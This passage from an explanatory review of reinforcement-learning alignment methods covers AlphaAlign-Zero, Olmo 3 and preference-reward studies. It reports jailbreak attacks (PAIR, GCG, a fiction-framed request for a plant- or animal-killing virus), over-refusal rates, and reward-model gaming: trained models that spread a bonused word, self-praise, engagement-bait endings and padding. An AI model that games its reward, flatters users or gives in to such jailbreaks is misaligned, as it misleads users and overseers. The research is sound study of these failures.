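The minus sign discourages needless refusal. Suppose half the requests are harmful, and the model refuses a share $p$ of the harmful ones and a share $q$ of the harmless ones. The refusal term then averages

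$$\frac{r_a\,p}{2} - \frac{r_a\,q}{2} = \frac{r_a\,(p - q)}{2}$$

A model that refuses every request or none gets zero reward, so a model can gain reward only by telling harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones gets $0.4\,r_a$.

The training set was close to that even split, with 3,000 harmful requests, 3,000 ordinary ones, and the 450 requests of XSTest. Half of the 3,000 harmful requests were reworded to disguise their purpose. Each request was labeled harmful or harmless, and the training used no examples of refusals or safety reasoning.

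Zhang and colleagues plot AlphaAlign-Zero's attack success and over-refusal rates but don't give figures in the text. They report that the model recognised harmful requests early in training and its over-refusal rate kept falling afterwards. It was also safer in their tests than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Alibaba's chat-tuned version. One test prompt, framed as dystopian fiction, requested a virus to kill plants or animals and specified how the reply should begin. The Instruct model used that opening, while AlphaAlign-Zero called the idea dangerous and refused.

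The paper does give figures for a fuller version of the method, which starts from chat-tuned models and adds a reward for helpfulness. These models had already been trained on demonstrations, but the results still let us compare further training on examples with further training on a reward. The table shows how often attacks on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct succeeded. WildGuardTest is a fixed set of requests, PAIR uses another model to keep rewriting a request until it works, and GCG adds a computed string of characters. The last column covers harmless requests that resemble ones a model should refuse.

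| Further training | WildGuardTest | PAIR | GCG | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 67.7% | 49.0% | 88.9% |
| Example refusals | 18.5% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 86.5% |
| Example safety reasoning | 9.4% | 8.6% | 9.6% | 74.9% |
| AlphaAlign reward | 6.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 91.3% |

The reward did better than either set of examples, and it was the only method here that made the model accept more harmless requests. Its advantage was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter version. Training that version on example refusals limited PAIR to a 0.2% success rate, the same as AlphaAlign, but the model accepted 87.3% of harmless requests, compared with 93.1% for AlphaAlign. Some of the advantage may come from the template, which prompts the model to consider safety before it answers.

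The phrase list is a crude test of refusal. It includes "I am not", so a helpful reply that begins "I am not a doctor, but" counts as a refusal. A response that apologises and then helps with a crime would also count as one. The researchers used the same check as the first step in measuring attack success, so that measure could miss harmful responses that include an apology.

AlphaAlign-Zero's reward did not depend on answer quality, so a useless reply to a harmless question received the same reward as a good one. In the fuller version, a reward model scores each reply, and replies that score above their group's average get a bonus.

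Zhang and colleagues argue that the base model already understood which requests were harmful and that RL taught it to act on this. The Olmo 3 base model's selective refusals support this claim. But Qwen2.5 base models behave much like assistants before any RL, and the template for the one they trained already contained its refusal sentence. A base model from before ChatGPT, with a plainer template, would be a harder test of the claim.

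### How Olmo 3's instruction-following and chat models earned their rewards

For the Olmo 3 instruction-following model, Ettinger and colleagues also used a reward that code can compute. Each request came with up to five constraints on the reply, and the reward was 1 if the reply met all of them and 0 otherwise, regardless of how well it was written.

Training the general-chat model required a judge. Qwen3 32B, a chat-tuned model from Alibaba, scored each reply from 0 to 1. The chat requests came from a pool with equal numbers from three sources: exam questions with expert answers, real conversations with chatbots, and Tülu 3, a collection of instruction data. For the Tülu requests, the team extracted reference answers from the example responses, and the judge compared the model's replies with them. The reward therefore depended on example responses that the model never saw during training.

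Ettinger and colleagues show that training rewards rose, but they report no chat or instruction-following benchmark results for the RL-Zero models. It is therefore unclear how helpful these models became. The model card for *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math*, from the Allen Institute (Ai2), describes the whole family as experimental and meant for studying RL, so Ai2 may never have tested them as assistants.

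The same constraint reward did work for Olmo 3 7B Think, which had already been through SFT and preference training. It was one of several rewards in the final RL stage, during which the model's IFEval score rose from 75.9 to 88.2. Some of that gain reflects practice, because some of the training constraints came from IFEval. But the score on IFBench, which uses constraints the model hadn't trained on, also rose, from 28.3 to 41.6.

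Rewarding a model only for following constraints can make its replies worse in other ways. When the team trained a fine-tuned Olmo model only on IFEval-style requests, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. Mixing in chat requests scored by the judge prevented the fall. The RL-Zero instruction-following model was trained without such a judge, so it is more plausible that its low unsafe rate is partly due to poor replies.

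Rewarding the general-chat model for helpfulness did not make it clearly safer than its base model in tests by Latif and colleagues.

### Preference rewards on ordinary requests

The best evidence on helpfulness comes from Bhaskar, Ye and Chen's *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025). They applied RL to two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with no supervised stage, using about 7,500 real requests from chatbot users. Their template was close to DeepSeek's and described an Assistant that plans inside think tags and then responds.

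Instead of an answer key, the team used Skywork, an existing reward model trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. Skywork scored only the response, so the reasoning trace went unrewarded, as in R1-Zero. The team also tried having Skywork score the trace in a model that had first learned from examples, and that model's average over seven tests fell from 42.1 to 36.4.

GRPO sampled eight responses per request and compared their scores. Skywork's scores can rank bad responses against each other, which right-or-wrong scores can't, so nearly every group has a better response to reinforce, even when all of a base model's responses are poor. The run lasted only 120 steps, or about 60,000 responses, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero.

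The table compares the results with those of the official chat models from Meta and Alibaba. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100, where 0 means a reply is about as good as GPT-4's. The AlpacaEval scores aren't comparable with DeepSeek's because the judge was different. The table also includes Qwen2.5-7B from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained by RL on maths alone.

| Model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing | IFBench | MMLU-Redux |
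|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | −88.2 | 1.6 | 31.8 | 16.7 | 26.5 |
| Llama, preference RL | 7.2 | 34.0 | 49.0 | 18.0 | 56.2 |
| Llama, official chat model | −7.0 | 32.1 | 55.0 | 23.8 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | −68.4 | 4.4 | 36.7 | 17.3 | 59.9 |
| Qwen, maths RL | 4.9 | 35.4 | 53.2 | not given | not given |
| Qwen, preference RL | 22.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 18.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen, official chat model | 22.2 | 37.1 | 49.8 | 28.2 | 75.4 |

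Both models beat their official counterparts by more than five points on average across three chat tests. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that Meta's pipeline for the Llama chat model used over 25 million examples. But Qwen only tied on WildBench, and most of its lead came from AlpacaEval. Across all seven tests, Llama was slightly behind the official model, 28.7 to 30.8, while Qwen was slightly ahead, 36.4 to 35.0.

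Neither model learned to follow exact instructions. Their IFBench scores barely differed from those of the base models, which met a sixth of the constraints but failed at almost everything else. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute a similar problem on IFEval to the reward model, after preference RL lowered the scores of models first trained on examples. A model that predicts which response people would prefer can't easily detect whether a response follows an instruction such as "do not use commas". *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training open models, reports the same difficulty with a newer Skywork model and leaves instruction-following requests out of its preference stage. A program like Olmo's seems to check this part of helpfulness better than a reward model does.

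Maths RL alone produced much of the improvement in Qwen, including about four fifths of the rise on WildBench. The base model's score may be artificially low, because R1-style templates can stop Qwen models from answering properly. If so, much of the gain from both kinds of RL came from restoring the model's ability to respond. This explanation fits another experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, in which they applied maths RL to a Llama model that had already learned to respond from examples. Its scores fell slightly, from 29.7 to 28.5 on AlpacaEval and from −1.6 to −1.8 on WildBench.

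### What example responses still add

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained the same base models on about 6,000 example responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without preference RL afterwards. The table gives the average of the three chat tests and the creative-writing score.

| Training | Llama: chat | Llama: writing | Qwen: chat | Qwen: writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −28.7 | 31.8 | −20.8 | 36.7 |
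| Examples only | 11.5 | 75.1 | 18.8 | 69.5 |
| Preference RL only | 15.6 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 54.0 |
| Examples, then preference RL | 35.4 | 80.9 | 34.7 | 65.7 |

RL with the reward alone produced better chat than training on the examples alone, but much worse creative writing. This may be because a base model given a short template rarely writes a good story chapter, so RL has few to reinforce, whereas the examples supply good chapters directly.

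Training on examples before RL also helped Llama more than Qwen, raising its chat score by about 20 points compared with 6. Qwen's pretraining probably included a good deal of instruction data, which may have had some of the same effect.

Results without demonstrations also depended heavily on the algorithm. Bhaskar and colleagues tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. It raised Llama's chat average only from −28.7 to −21.1 and Qwen's from −20.8 to 3.7. The DPO pairs came from responses the model wrote before training, and if nearly all of those were bad, the better one in each pair was usually bad too. GRPO samples new responses as the model improves. PPO does too, but it worked only for Llama (13.4) and left Qwen at −19.4. Bhaskar and colleagues don't explain why.

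Newer work on preference rewards mostly starts from models already trained on demonstrations. *RRC* (2026), which turns a judge's rankings into rewards in a different way, reuses Bhaskar and colleagues' data but keeps the supervised stage. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, start from Meta's chat-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The evidence for skipping demonstrations on open-ended requests therefore comes largely from two small models.

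### Gaming the reward model

DeepSeek left reward models out of R1-Zero because it expected the model to exploit them over a long training run. It used two for R1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of replies. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, varying the order of the replies, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected replies across the dataset so that the model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines, and it scored each response separately.

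DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit them. The model had already trained on a large set of examples by then, so we can't tell from its gains in that stage what preference rewards would have done alone.

Bhaskar and colleagues measured how quickly a model learns to exploit a flaw in its reward. They added a bonus to Skywork's score whenever a response contained the word "absolutely", and trained two Llama models that had already learned from examples. In the model that reasons before responding, the word appeared in 1% of responses at the start, 15% after 40 steps and 96% after 70. The model that responds directly took longer but reached 95% by step 100. Even the initial 1% is about five of the 512 responses in each step, which is enough for GRPO to begin reinforcing the word. RL can evidently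 make a rare habit, wanted or unwanted, almost universal within 100 steps without demonstrations.

The Skywork reward, without any added bonus, gave the reasoning model some dubious habits familiar from chatbots. Over the course of RL, the share of responses containing self-praise, such as calling the answer "comprehensive", rose by 22 percentage points. The share ending with an offer meant to keep the user talking rose by 23 points. Responses also grew by about 170 words.

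The quality of the reward model therefore matters a great deal. RL raised the chat average of the same example-trained Llama from 11.5 to only 14.8 with a weaker reward model, ArmoRM, but to 39.0 with a newer version of Skywork. *Rufus-Air* reports that one set of varied requests was too hard for its reward model to score reliably, and that training on this set made the language model worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

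Umer and colleagues think a single score is the wrong reward for open-ended requests. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which a single score per response can't represent. Their method compares responses along several dimensions, and they report that it resists gaming over long runs. If that also holds for base models, developers could train them on preferences for longer. Such runs have been short so far, at 120 steps for Bhaskar and colleagues and under 200 for AlphaAlign, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

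### How other people's preferences enter through the reward

A model trained on preferences without demonstrations still gets guidance about how to behave. With Skywork, the guidance comes from people's choices between responses. With DeepSeek's helpfulness model, it comes from DeepSeek-V3, a chat-tuned assistant, and with Olmo's chat reward, it comes from Qwen3. DeepSeek's language consistency reward is simpler because the developers chose the norm and wrote a formula for it.

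Some rewards use reference answers, which are effectively demonstrations. Olmo's judge compared some replies with reference answers taken from instruction data. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested the BLEUBERI models, which other researchers had trained from base models by rewarding replies that shared words and phrases with a reference response. The Qwen version scored 29.5 on AlpacaEval, below the 35.4 of the model trained only on maths.

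That maths model is better evidence that helpfulness can emerge unaided, because its reward contained no information about which replies people like. The main reason to doubt this evidence is the base model's pretraining.

AlphaAlign-Zero's refusals depended on labels that marked each request as harmful or harmless. If someone swapped the labels, the same reward would train the model to help with crimes and refuse ordinary requests, and Zhang and colleagues warn that mismatched labels could cause this kind of damage. But each label holds at most one bit of information, so all 6,450 hold at most 6,450 bits, or about 800 bytes. That is enough to mark which requests to refuse in training, but far too little to teach the model what a virus or a bomb is, or why a disguised request for one is still dangerous, so the model must have learned that from its pretraining text.
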